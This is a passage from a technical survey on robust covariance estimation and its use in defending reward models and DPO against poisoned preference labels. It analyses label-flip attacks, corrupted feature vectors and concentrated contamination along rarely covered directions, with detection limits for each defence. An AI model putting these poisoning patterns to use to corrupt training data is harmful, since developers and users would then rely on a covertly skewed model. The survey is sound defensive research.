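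*Robust M-Estimation of Scatter Matrices via Precision Structure Shrinkage* (Nikai, Goto and Tsukuda, 2026) lists the usual weight functions. A Huber-type weight is 1 when a point's squared distance s is at most a threshold c, and c/s beyond it. A t-type weight is (p + ν)/(s + ν), which comes from assuming that the p-dimensional data follow a multivariate t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. With p = 2 and ν = 1, the t-type weight is 1.5 at squared distance 1 and 0.1 at squared distance 29.

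A point's contribution to V depends on the product ψ(s) = s·w(s). Maronna's conditions require that ψ never decrease with distance and never exceed some bound K. For the t-type weight, K = p + ν. A very distant point therefore has a limited effect on V, but the effect doesn't fall back to zero, so these estimators aren't redescending.

### Tyler's estimator

Tyler (1987), in *A Distribution-Free M-Estimator of Multivariate Scatter*, took the limiting case in which ψ is constant. The weight is p/s, and the estimate solves the fixed-point equation

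$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p}{s_i}\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where s is again the squared distance, now measured with Σ. Multiplying a point by 10 multiplies both xxᵀ and s by 100, and the two changes cancel, so the estimate depends only on each point's direction from the centre. As a result, the length ξ drops out, and for a known centre the estimator behaves identically for every continuous elliptical distribution, however heavy its tails.

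In this example, the three points in the plane are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 10), the centre is at the origin, and the estimator starts from the identity matrix.

1. The squared distances are 10, 10 and 100.
2. Dividing each matrix xxᵀ by its squared distance and adding up gives 1.8 for the horizontal entry, 1.2 for the vertical one and 0 off the diagonal, because the first two points cancel there.
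3. Multiplying by p/n = 2/3 gives a new Σ with 1.2 and 0.8 on the diagonal, a ratio of 1.5.

Under this Σ the squared distances are 8.75, 8.75 and 125, and another round raises the ratio to 2. Further rounds raise it to 2.4 and 2.67, and it converges to 3, where the diagonal entries of Σ are 1.5 and 0.5. The final weights are 0.25 for each of the first two points and 0.01 for the third. Moving the third point from (0, 10) to (0, 1000) cuts its weight to 0.000001 and leaves Σ unchanged. The ordinary scatter about the origin is 6 horizontally and 34 vertically, so its ellipse is wrongly stretched in the vertical direction.

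When the iteration starts from the identity matrix, the first round produces, up to scale, the spatial sign covariance matrix. This is itself an estimator, and it weights points by ordinary distance instead of Mahalanobis distance. Later rounds adapt the weights to the shape of the point cloud.

Tyler showed that his estimator minimises the largest asymptotic variance over elliptical distributions. Adrover (1998) found in *Minimax bias-robust estimation of the dispersion matrix of a multivariate distribution* that it also minimises the maximum bias when the location is known. If the location is unknown, one can apply the estimator to differences between pairs of points, but a single bad point then contaminates every difference that includes it.

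### The minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator discards points outright. Given n points and a chosen number h between n/2 and n, it finds the subset of h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is the subset with the smallest covariance ellipsoid. The subset's mean is the estimated centre, and its covariance, multiplied by a constant that corrects for keeping only the most central points, is the estimated scatter.

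Checking every subset is feasible only for tiny datasets, so the FastMCD algorithm searches by repeating a "C-step", which computes the mean and covariance of a subset, uses them to measure every point's distance, and takes the h closest points as the next subset. The covariance determinant never rises from one step to the next, but the search can stop at a subset that isn't the best one. FastMCD therefore starts from many random sets of p + 1 points, which are less likely than larger sets to contain outliers. It runs two C-steps from each start and continues with only the ten best results.

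The raw MCD loses precision by discarding up to half the data when most of it is good. Hubert and colleagues report that, with h near n/2 and two-dimensional Gaussian data, its diagonal variance estimates have 6% of the efficiency of the sample covariance, so 100 points give about the precision that the sample covariance gets from six. A second stage recovers much of the loss by measuring every point's distance with the raw estimate, giving weight 1 to points within the 97.5% cut-off and 0 to the rest, and recomputing the mean and covariance. Efficiency rises from 6% to 45.5% in two dimensions and from 20.5% to 82% in ten.

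### Breakdown, and contamination in a plane

A scatter estimate breaks down when its longest axis grows without limit or its shortest shrinks to zero. Tyler (1986) proved in *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* that, for M-estimators with a known centre, the breakdown point is the smaller of 1/K and 1 − p/K. Since K must exceed p, the breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1). In *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals*, Dümbgen and Tyler obtained breakdown points of 1/(p + ν) for the t-type estimator and 1/p for Tyler's estimator. The MCD reaches roughly (n − p + 1)/2n with the best choice of h.

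| Estimator | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance, 1,000 points | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| t-type M-estimator, ν = 1 | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| Tyler's estimator | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| MCD, 1,000 points | 49.9% | 49.5% | 45% |

With the 4,000 features that a reward model might have, 1/(p + 1) is 0.025%.

Tyler's 1986 report traces the low figure to one kind of contamination, in which the bad points lie in a line or plane through the centre. If the data are rescaled so that V becomes the identity matrix, the weighted average of the squared coordinates must equal 1 along every axis, and these averages add up to p. A distant bad point contributes up to K before averaging. If a fraction ε of such points all lie along one axis, they contribute up to εK to an average that must equal 1, so the estimator fails once ε reaches 1/K. If they are spread evenly over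 all p axes, the same εK is divided among averages that add up to p, so the estimator survives until ε reaches p/K.

Points near the centre cause the other limit, 1 − p/K, because they can shrink the ellipsoid. Choosing K = 2p balances the two limits, and Tyler proved that some M-estimators then have a breakdown point near one half, provided the contamination isn't coplanar. Dümbgen and Tyler showed that Tyler's own estimator has a breakdown point of r/p if the bad points don't concentrate near any subspace of fewer than r dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the breakdown point is 1% if the bad points lie on a single line and 30% if they occupy at least 30 dimensions.

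In *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery*, Lerman and Zhang (2026) describe how Tyler's iteration behaves past the threshold, when a k-dimensional subspace of p-dimensional space holds at least a fraction k/p of the points. If no other subspace holds as many points relative to its dimension, the iteration converges to a flat ellipsoid lying entirely inside that subspace. This is useful in their application, where the points in the subspace are the good data, but harmful when those points are bad. In 100 dimensions, the ellipsoid can collapse onto a line that holds just 1% of the points. The Mahalanobis distance of every honest point off the line then goes to infinity, and its weight goes to zero.

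Tyler questioned whether the low breakdown point is a defect, because a nearly flat ellipsoid is easy to notice and its longest axes indicate where to look for the bad points. That is a fair defence if somebody inspects the estimate, but it doesn't help an automatic procedure that only applies the weights. In simulations, Nikai and colleagues found that Tyler's estimator deteriorated when the outliers were clustered, even when there were more points than dimensions.

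The MCD avoids the 1/(p + 1) limit but requires n > 2p, and Hubert and colleagues recommend n > 5p. With 200 points in 100 dimensions, its breakdown point would be at most 25%, and no affine equivariant estimator can do better. For an affine equivariant estimator, rotating or rescaling the features changes the estimate to match and leaves the distances unchanged. Tyler and Yi (2020), in *Breakdown points of penalized and hybrid M-estimators of covariance*, give up that property by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the M-estimator's equation. This keeps the ellipsoid from collapsing, and they prove that under a condition on the weights no amount of contamination can break the estimate. However, the added matrix pulls the ellipsoid towards a sphere, and an estimate can have the wrong shape even if it doesn't break down.

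### How accurate the estimates can be

A breakdown point doesn't say how large the error is below it. For Huber contamination, Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, settled the best possible rate. The largest error in any direction is of order

$$\sqrt{p/n} + \epsilon,$$

and no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The first term is the usual sampling error. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 points it is about 0.1, so contamination of up to about 10% doesn't change the order of the error. The result covers Gaussian data and, under a mild condition, other elliptical distributions.

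Chen, Gao and Ren's estimator extends the median to ellipsoids. A candidate matrix Γ defines a width in every direction. For each direction, the estimator computes the share of points within that width and the share outside it, and keeps the smaller. The "depth" of Γ is the lowest of these shares over all directions. The estimator picks the deepest Γ, which comes closest to splitting the data in half in every direction. Searching over all directions takes exponential time, and they recommend the method only up to about ten dimensions.

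Novikov gives a polynomial-time algorithm that withstands strong contamination with error of order ε log(1/ε), and he argues that no polynomial-time method is likely to do better. The algorithm projects the points onto a sphere, which removes their lengths as in Tyler's estimator, and then filters out directions with suspicious variance. The theorem requires ε to be at least of order (log p)/p and the scatter not to be concentrated in a few directions. It also requires about p²/ε² points. For 100 dimensions and 10% contamination, that is a million points, compared with about 10,000 for the depth estimator. The exact condition also includes a factor of (log p)⁵, about 2,000 in this case, and an unspecified constant, so it gives the rate at which the required number of points grows but not the number to collect.

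*A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method that needs fewer points at lower contamination rates, roughly proportional to p when ε is well below 1/√p and the tails are light. The distribution also need not be elliptical. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) bounds the covariance error at order ε log²(1/ε) for log-concave distributions, which include many lopsided shapes, but its method needs more than polynomial time and data.

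Tyler's estimator also has an optimal bound, but the bound assumes that every point comes from the elliptical distribution, so it doesn't cover contaminated data. *Optimal Bounds for Tyler's M-Estimator for Elliptical Distributions* (Lau and Ramachandran, 2025) proves that about p/ε² points give an error of at most ε, where ε is the desired accuracy, not a contamination rate. It shows that heavy-tailed data need no more points than Gaussian data, and that Tyler's iteration converges quickly with a number of points proportional to p.

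### Ten points, five sets of weights

Suppose there are eight honest points, (±10, ±1) and (±4, ±2) with every combination of signs, and two bad points, both at (0, 8). The honest points have a variance of 58 horizontally and 2.5 vertically, a ratio of 23.2. The bad points are closer to the origin than the four honest points at (±10, ±1), so Euclidean distance from the origin can't separate them from the honest points. Their Mahalanobis distance, computed with the honest points' covariance, is 5.1, well above the cut-off of 2.72.

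Including the bad points raises the vertical variance about the origin to 14.8 and lowers the horizontal variance to 46.4. The bad points' distance falls to 2.1, and no point is flagged. The table gives each estimator's weights, scaled to average 1 over the ten points, and the resulting ratio of horizontal to vertical variance. All the estimators fix the centre at the origin except the MCD, which estimates it.

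| Estimator | Weight of each (±10, ±1) | Weight of each (±4, ±2) | Weight of each bad point | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Spatial sign covariance | 0.37 | 1.85 | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| t-type M-estimator, ν = 1 | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| Tyler's estimator | 0.76 | 1.67 | 0.15 | 8.3 |
| MCD, h = 8, reweighted | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 23.2 |

The spatial sign covariance gives the bad points more weight than it gives half of the honest ones, because it measures distance without regard to the shape of the cloud. The t-type and Tyler estimators adapt to the shape and weight the bad points far less, but their ratios are still well below the 21.5 and 20 they would give on the honest points alone. In Tyler's estimator every point contributes equally once its weight is applied, so two bad points out of ten supply a fifth of the total, all of it in the vertical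 direction. Moving them to (0, 80) wouldn't change Tyler's ratio and would lower the t-type ratio only to about 6.5, whereas the ratio from the sample covariance would fall to 0.04.

The MCD selects the eight honest points because their covariance has the smallest determinant, 58 × 2.5 = 145. The next-best subset contains both bad points, leaves out (10, 1) and (10, −1), and has a determinant of 356. A C-step that starts from this subset stays there because the two omitted points are the farthest from its centre, which is why FastMCD needs many starts. The correction for keeping 80% of the points multiplies the honest covariance by 1.67. Under the corrected covariance, the bad points are at distance 3.9 and get weight 0, while every honest point is well inside the cut-off.

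This works only because the bad points are far outside the honest ellipse. If they were at (0, 3) instead, the MCD would keep all ten points at full weight. The sample covariance would have a variance ratio of 12.2, about half the honest value, and none of the ten points would look unusual.

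## What can an elliptical estimator see in single comparisons?

A robust elliptical estimator needs each comparison to be represented as a point. The feature difference x describes the two responses but leaves out the rater's choice. The obvious way to include the choice is to use the signed vector z = yx, where y = +1 if the rater picked A and y = −1 if the rater picked B. This vector points from the rejected response to the preferred one. A wrong label reflects the point through the origin.

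### Flipping labels leaves the ellipsoid unchanged

When the centre is fixed at zero, a scatter estimator uses each point only through the matrix zzᵀ and the squared distance zᵀV⁻¹z. Because y² = 1,

$$zz^\top = y^2\,xx^\top = xx^\top, \qquad z^\top V^{-1} z = x^\top V^{-1} x.$$

Neither expression contains the label y, so the sample covariance about zero, the spatial sign covariance, Maronna's estimators and Tyler's estimator return the same ellipsoid and weights whatever the labels are. An adversary could flip any number of labels without changing the output. More data or a different weight function would not make the flips detectable.

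The ten points of the last section show this if we treat them as the signed vectors of ten comparisons. Reversing the label of the honest comparison at (10, 1) moves it to (−10, −1), where another honest point already lies. Tyler's estimator gives it a weight of 0.76 both before and after the flip.

Some estimators, such as the MCD, estimate the centre instead of fixing it. Honest raters usually pick the better response, so the centre μ of the signed vectors lies away from zero, in the direction of higher reward, and a flipped point is slightly farther from it. If S is the scatter around that centre, the squared distance is

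$$(z-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(z-\mu) = x^\top S^{-1}x - 2\,\mu^\top S^{-1}z + \mu^\top S^{-1}\mu,$$

and only the middle term depends on the label. Suppose there are 100 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the margins have a standard deviation of 1. Flipping a label at a margin of 3, where 95% of honest raters agree, then raises the squared distance by about 6. But squared distances vary among honest comparisons with a standard deviation of about 14, and with 4,000 features that rises to about 89. For Gaussian features, the middle term is just a multiple of the margin θ·z. Whatever the distance reveals about the label is thus already in the fitted reward, without the noise from all the other features.

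### Gradients keep the length and lose the direction

We can also represent each comparison by the gradient of its log-likelihood, which works even for networks without a fixed list of features. With a linear reward, the gradient is g = (1 − q)z, where q is the probability that the current model assigns to the recorded label. Flipping the label replaces z with −z and q with 1 − q, so the gradient becomes −qz. In the boiled egg example, the gradient for the unexpected label was 2.7 times as long as the gradient for the expected one.

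A scatter estimator centred at zero uses ggᵀ = (1 − q)²xxᵀ, which removes the reversal of direction caused by a flipped label but keeps the change in length. A label that contradicts the model therefore produces a point farther out, but so can an unusual pair of responses. For example, a correct label on a comparison with the same margin and a feature difference 2.7 times as long has a gradient as long as the flipped label's. When training starts with all weights at zero, q is one half for every comparison, so a flip doesn't change the length either. The same is true at the start of DPO, because the language model initially equals its reference.

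*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses the part of the gradient that labels can't affect. In a log-linear model, a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, and the vector's length is proportional to that of the feature difference. The defence, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons with the longest feature differences before training. This limits the possible damage from flips without identifying which labels were flipped.

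The experiments used 160,000 comparisons from SHP with 384 features, and flipped 30% of the labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the longest feature differences, the learned policy's divergence from a policy trained on clean data was 0.155 without trimming and 0.018 with it. This test favoured trimming, since the attacker and the defender ranked the comparisons by the same score and the defence deleted exactly the flipped ones. When the flips were random, only about 30% of the deleted comparisons had flipped labels, the same share as in the whole dataset.

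### Unusual responses do stand out

Distances between feature vectors are useful when the features themselves are bad. In the one-feature example from the section on errors, eight wrong labels at a feature difference of 100 were enough to flatten a reward fitted to 1,000 honest comparisons. Any robust scatter estimate would put those eight points about 100 units out and give them almost no weight. At a feature difference of 1, about 762 wrong labels did the same damage, but they lie at exactly the same distance as the honest comparisons, so an elliptical estimator can't reduce their effect at all.

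Extreme feature differences can come from garbled text, a response pasted in twice, or a rater who writes the prompts and wants to exploit the model. They can also come from honest comparisons on rare subjects. For example, the feature "states a dangerous dose" might differ between the responses in only 3% of comparisons. If it differs by 1 whenever it differs, its variance about zero is 0.03, and it alone adds 1/0.03 = 33 to the squared distance of every dose comparison. With ten features, the usual 97.5% cut-off is 20.5, so the rule would flag all the dose comparisons, whether their labels were right or wrong, and the reward model would learn nothing about doses.

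### Trimmed likelihood uses the labels

To use the labels, an estimator has to ask how well each one fits the reward. Trimmed maximum likelihood chooses the weights and the set of comparisons together, keeping the share 1 − ε that the reward explains best:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\ \max_{|S| = (1-\epsilon)n}\ \sum_{i \in S} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Searching over every set S is infeasible, so the usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It ranks the comparisons by their likelihood under the current reward and keeps the top fraction 1 − ε. Then it refits the reward to the comparisons it kept. It repeats both steps until the likelihood stops improving noticeably.

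Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons with a feature difference of 1 and a true weight of 2, so that honest raters pick A 881 times. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels leaves 805 for A and 195 for B, and ordinary logistic regression then gives a weight of 1.4. The algorithm starts with a weight of zero, where all labels are equally likely, so it drops an arbitrary 100 and again fits about 1.4. At that weight, labels for B are less likely than labels for A, so it drops 100 labels for B instead and fits the remaining 805 to 95. This gives a weight of 2.1, which another round doesn't change.

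The weight is nearly right, but the algorithm hasn't identified the flips. Of the 195 labels for B, about 88 are flips and 107 are honest choices of the worse response. Nothing distinguishes the two groups, so fewer than half of the 100 deleted labels are likely to be flips. If the labels had been clean, the same trimming would have left 881 labels for A and 19 for B, giving a weight of 3.8, almost double the true one. Trimming 12% of the clean labels would have removed every label for B and made the weight infinite, which is one reason the algorithm for preference data also limits the size of θ.

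In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested their method against trimmed logistic regression in simulations with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and 10 or 50 features. They chose the trimmed share for each dataset using clean validation labels, which a developer would rarely have. The table gives some of their averages. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true weights divided by the length of the true weights, and the angle measures the error in direction alone.

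| Flips | Measure | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relative error | 0.162 | 0.722 |
| Random, 10–40% | Relative error | 0.632 | 0.410 |
| Random, 10–40% | Angle | 22° | 22° |
| 5–10%, only at margins of 3.5 or more | Angle | 8.6° | 5.4° |

Under random flips, trimming corrected only the scale of the weights, because random flips don't bias their direction when the features are Gaussian. In the last row, the trimmed fit found 94% of the flips, and 95% of the labels it removed were flips. The true margins in that simulation had a standard deviation of 4, so many comparisons were easy, and a wrong label on an easy comparison stands out. When flips could occur at margins as low as 1.5, detection fell to 73%. No method can reliably tell whether a single label on a close comparison is wrong.

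### What the theory promises for bad labels

Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the alternating algorithm works against an adversary who inspects the data and replaces a fraction ε of the labels. They assume sub-Gaussian features, meaning that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction, and a true θ of bounded length. With enough comparisons, of order p/ε² for p features, the error in θ is at most of order

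$$\epsilon \log(1/\epsilon)$$

for binary labels. No estimator can do better than order ε, so the bound is within a logarithm of the best possible. Earlier polynomial-time methods had guarantees of order √ε, although under weaker assumptions about the tails. The theorem covers only ε below some small unspecified constant, and the example above suggests why. Trimming 1% of the clean labels gives a weight of 2.09 instead of 2, a tolerable error, whereas trimming 10% gives 3.8.

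The alternating search may stop short of the global optimum, but Awasthi and colleagues show that any point where it can stop is close to the truth. Suppose it stops at a wrong θ. The honest comparisons in the kept set pull θ towards the truth, with a force that grows with the distance, and only the bad comparisons in the kept set can balance that pull. Each of these must fit the current reward at least as well as any honest comparison that the algorithm dropped, because otherwise swapping the two would improve the likelihood. The surviving bad labels are therefore not very surprising under the current reward, so each exerts only a limited pull. Their feature differences are uncorrupted, and in sub-Gaussian data no small subset can have much total weight along any one direction. These two limits keep the combined pull of the bad labels to about ε log(1/ε).

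The theorem also covers binomial regression, where each observation is a count of successes in m trials. In preference data, that would be m raters judging the same pair, with the number of votes for A as the label. The bound becomes

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\epsilon)\,\log(1/\epsilon)}{m}},$$

which shrinks roughly as 1/√m. At ε = 0.1, going from one vote to 16 lowers it from 0.23 to 0.085, before constants.

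But this ε counts comparisons with a corrupted total, and one bad vote is enough to corrupt a total. If 5% of raters are bad and 16 randomly chosen raters judge each pair, 56% of the pairs include at least one bad vote, which is far more than the theorem allows. With four raters per pair the share is 19% and the bound is 0.21, worse than the 0.15 for one rater per pair. These figures are pessimistic, because the theorem assumes the adversary can replace the whole count, while one bad rater changes it by at most one. Still, the improvement with m applies to errors that affect all votes on a comparison at once, such as an interface that displayed the two responses in the wrong order. To use repeated labels against bad raters, one would group the labels by rater instead of by comparison.

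### Corrupted features need a separate filter

The argument fails when the adversary also controls the features. An invented comparison with a very large feature difference can fit the current reward well enough to avoid being trimmed and still shift θ substantially. Awasthi and colleagues therefore clean the features first. They whiten the data, rescaling it so that the honest feature differences have variance 1 in every direction, and then remove or downweight points that give some direction too much variance. If 5% of the points lie 10 units out along one axis, for instance, the variance along that axis is about 6 instead of 1. After this filtering, the trimmed likelihood has the same guarantee as before.

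Whitening requires the covariance matrix of the honest features, which the theorem assumes is known. This assumption is harmless when only the labels are bad, since all the features in the dataset are honest. It is a strong assumption when the features may be bad too, unless the developer supplied the response pairs and still has the originals.

Mandal and colleagues replace the known covariance with a robust estimate. Their algorithm uses one third of the comparisons to estimate the average of xxᵀ, another third to filter the whitened features and fit the reward by trimmed likelihood, and the last third to learn the policy with a robust reinforcement learning method.

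The covariance and filtering steps protect against bad features, and the trimming step protects against bad labels. Neither the covariance estimate nor the filter uses labels, and flipping a label leaves the average of xxᵀ unchanged. Mandal and colleagues point out that alternating optimisation works on its own only if the corruption is limited to the preferences. Nika and colleagues use trimmed likelihood in the same way to estimate a separate reward for each of several interacting agents. None of these steps considers who gave each label, so 500 wrong labels from one rater are treated as 500 unrelated errors.

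The covariance estimate also requires many comparisons. Its relative error is of order ε log(1/ε), but the number of comparisons needed for this accuracy grows as a power of the number of features, and that power rises as ε falls. With 100 features and ε = 0.5%, the filtering step alone needs something like a billion comparisons, if we ignore the constants in the proof. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in a simulated grid world with linear rewards and left fine-tuning language models to future work.

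### Why coverage matters

A small error in θ is possible only if the data contain information about every feature. Suppose that in every comparison about boiling eggs, the correct answer is also 200 words shorter. With length measured in hundreds of words, every feature difference is then (1, −2) or (−1, 2), and the data determine only the margin between the two answers. If that margin is 1, the weights for correctness and length could be (1, 0), (0, −0.5) or (3, 1). All three fit the labels equally well, but (3, 1) rewards length, and a language model trained on it would learn to write longer answers.

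Mandal and colleagues measure the policy gap, the difference in true expected reward between the target policy and the learned one. They prove bounds on it under three assumptions about coverage. The table's last column shows how much each bound falls when ε drops from 1% to 0.01% with everything else fixed.

| Coverage | What the data must contain | Growth of the policy gap with ε | Reduction from 1% to 0.01% |
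|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Variation in every feature direction | Nearly ε | 41-fold |
| Low relative condition number | Variation in the directions in which the target policy differs from the data | ε^(1/4) | 3-fold |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | Enough variation along the target policy's average features | √ε | 10-fold |

Under uniform coverage, the fitted θ is close to the true one, and the algorithm can optimise the fitted reward. Without uniform coverage, the two vectors may be far apart even though their likelihoods are close. In that case, Mandal and colleagues collect all the rewards whose likelihood is nearly as high as the best fit's and plan pessimistically, choosing a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward in the set. In the egg example, such a policy wouldn't rely on length, because some plausible rewards increase with length and others decrease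 with it. Finding the least favourable reward requires many calls to the reinforcement learning method. In the case with the ε^(1/4) bound, the number of calls grows as the fifth power of the number of features, which rules out using the algorithm on language models.

The first row of the table relies on an assumption that is very demanding in high dimensions. If the features have length at most 1, the theorem requires the variance of the feature differences to be at least 5ε in every direction, where ε is the contamination rate. Two such features differ by at most 2, so the variances along all p directions add up to at most 4, and the smallest is at most 4/p. The contamination rate therefore can't exceed 0.8/p, which is 0.8% with 100 features and 0.02% with 4,000. Allowing longer features relaxes this limit, but the error bound contains a factor of e^(2L), where L is the maximum length,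 which is nearly 500 million at L = 10.

These limits are close to the breakdown point of 1/(p + 1) for M-estimators of scatter. In both cases, the adversary can concentrate on the direction with the least honest data. In preference data, these directions often correspond to rare subjects, such as doses of medicine. A feature filter worsens coverage there if it deletes the few honest comparisons.

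## Can a wrong label be recognised from the fitted reward?

Trimmed likelihood deletes the labels that the fitted reward makes least probable. Newer methods use the same evidence to shrink, cap or reverse a suspicious label's effect instead of deleting it. All of these methods are limited by how much information one label carries, even if the reward is exactly right.

### The limit for one label

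Luo and colleagues start from the most favourable case, in which we know the true reward and a label is equally likely to be honest or flipped. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the reward and honest if it agrees. This rule goes wrong when an honest rater picks the worse response. It also goes wrong when the rater picks the worse response and a flip then turns the label into one that agrees. In both cases the probability of error is the one that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the worse response:

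$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{|m|}},$$

where m is the margin. The error is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at 1, 12% at 2 and 4.7% at 3. A larger dataset can't reduce it, because the calculation already assumes the true reward.

Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder. If n comparisons all have margin m, the expected number of misjudged labels is about n·e^(−|m|), which falls below one only when |m| exceeds log n. For 10,000 comparisons that means a margin of 9.2, where an honest rater would pick the worse response about once in 10,000 tries. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above log n are enough, and that if a fixed share of the margins stays below some bound, the chance of identifying exactly the flipped labels goes to zero as the dataset grows.

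Flips are usually rarer than honest labels, which makes a contradiction with the fitted reward weaker evidence of a flip. Suppose 10,000 comparisons have a margin of 2 and 10% of the labels are flipped. Of the 9,000 honest labels, 1,073 contradict the reward, and of the 1,000 flips, 881 do. A label that contradicts the reward therefore has only a 45% probability of being wrong, so leaving it unchanged is more likely to be correct than reversing it. The trimming example in the last section had the same margin and flip rate, which is why fewer than half of the deleted labels were likely to be flips. The other 119 flips agree with the reward, so they don't look suspicious.

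In general, the odds that a contradicting label is wrong are e^|m| × ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the share of flipped labels.

| Margin | Contradicting labels that are wrong, ε = 10% | Contradicting labels that are wrong, ε = 30% | Flips that contradict the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 54% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 88% |
| 3 | 69% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% | 99% |

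At ε = 10%, a label that contradicts the fitted reward is more likely wrong than right only if the margin exceeds 2.2, and at ε = 5% only if it exceeds 2.9. Margins of 2.1 would be enough to produce the 81% agreement found in the better datasets. So the margin in a typical comparison is probably too small for a contradiction alone to show that the label is wrong.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

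One response to this limit is to give up on finding the wrong labels and correct for their average effect. Let q be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded label. The ordinary loss, for reward models and for DPO, is −log q. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, or cDPO, in a 2023 note, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, followed with rDPO. Both use the loss of the recorded label and the loss of its reverse:

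$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log q - \epsilon \log(1-q),$$

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log q + \epsilon\log(1-q)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

The second term has opposite signs in the two losses, so it moves the fitted preference in opposite directions. In the earlier example, a flip rate of 20% turns a 90% preference into a reported 74%, which ordinary training fits. The cDPO loss fits 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 26% = 64%, shrinking a margin that the flips have already shrunk. The rDPO loss fits (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%, recovering the original preference. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with 10% random flips, the relative error of the weights was 0.364 for ordinary training, 0.443 for cDPO and 0.219 for rDPO.

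The rDPO correction requires a value for ε, and assuming flips where there are none increases the error. On clean labels in the same simulations, rDPO's error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for ordinary training. The loss for a single comparison also goes to minus infinity as q approaches 1, so a network flexible enough to fit each comparison separately can keep lowering the loss by inflating the margins.

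Neither method can identify a wrong label, because both treat all comparisons alike. A likelihood that John Copas proposed for logistic regression in 1988 does slightly better. It gives the recorded label the probability (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q), which never falls below ε. A label that strongly contradicts the fitted reward is then easily explained as a flip and has little effect on the fit.

### Capping a label's influence or letting it vanish

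Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gave each comparison a correction of its own. Their method, R3M, adds a shift δ to the margin in favour of the recorded label and charges a penalty proportional to the size of the shift:

$$-\log\sigma(m_i + \delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|.$$

The best shift has the closed form max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0), which is zero for every label that the reward supports well enough. For the others, the shift raises the label's probability to exactly 1 − λ. The ordinary gradient multiplies the feature difference by 1 − q, and the shift reduces this factor to λ for these labels. R3M therefore caps every label's factor at λ. A cap below one half would also affect labels that agree with the reward. Since the factor never exceeds 1 even without a cap, R3M can't cut it by more than half for a contradicting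 label unless it also affects labels that agree with the reward.

The theory behind R3M also requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. Its error bound contains a term proportional to the share of corrupted labels, so if that share stays at 10%, the term doesn't shrink with more data.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* argues for a redescending loss, in which a label's influence falls back to zero as q, the model's probability that the label is correct, approaches zero. The paper proves that DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two other variants lack this property, and proposes Hölder-DPO, which has it. The parameter γ controls how fast the influence falls. At the default, γ = 2, the training loss for one comparison is 2q³ − 3q².

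The table compares how strongly one label influences the reward under each method, with ε = 0.1 for the methods that need a flip rate and λ = 0.7 for R3M. A negative margin means the reward contradicts the label.

| Margin in favour of the recorded label | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
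| rDPO | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Copas's likelihood | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| R3M | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Hölder-DPO's row is symmetric because, at γ = 2, the loss of a label and the loss of its reverse always add up to −1. Reversing a label therefore reverses its gradient without changing the gradient's size. If every comparison has the same probability ε of being flipped, the flips multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2ε and don't change its direction, so a reward that minimises the loss on clean labels also minimises it with 40% random flips. The method can be robust to such flips without recognising any of them. The drawback is that the fitted reward shows which response wins but not by how much. Even on a question where honest raters split 60:40, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

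### What Hölder-DPO's noise estimates measure

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels in a dataset, and it flags as likely wrong the labels with the lowest q, the probability the model gives a label. Both depend on the assumption that a correct model gives flipped labels almost no probability. Formally, the average of q^γ over the flipped labels must be close to zero.

We can check this assumption against the limit for one label. With γ = 2 and a margin of 4, the average of q² is 0.02 over flipped labels and 0.95 over honest ones, so the assumption is reasonable. The averages are 0.10 and 0.69 at a margin of 2, 0.20 and 0.41 at a margin of 1, and equal at a margin of zero. The assumption is therefore reasonable only for comparisons on which honest raters almost never disagree.

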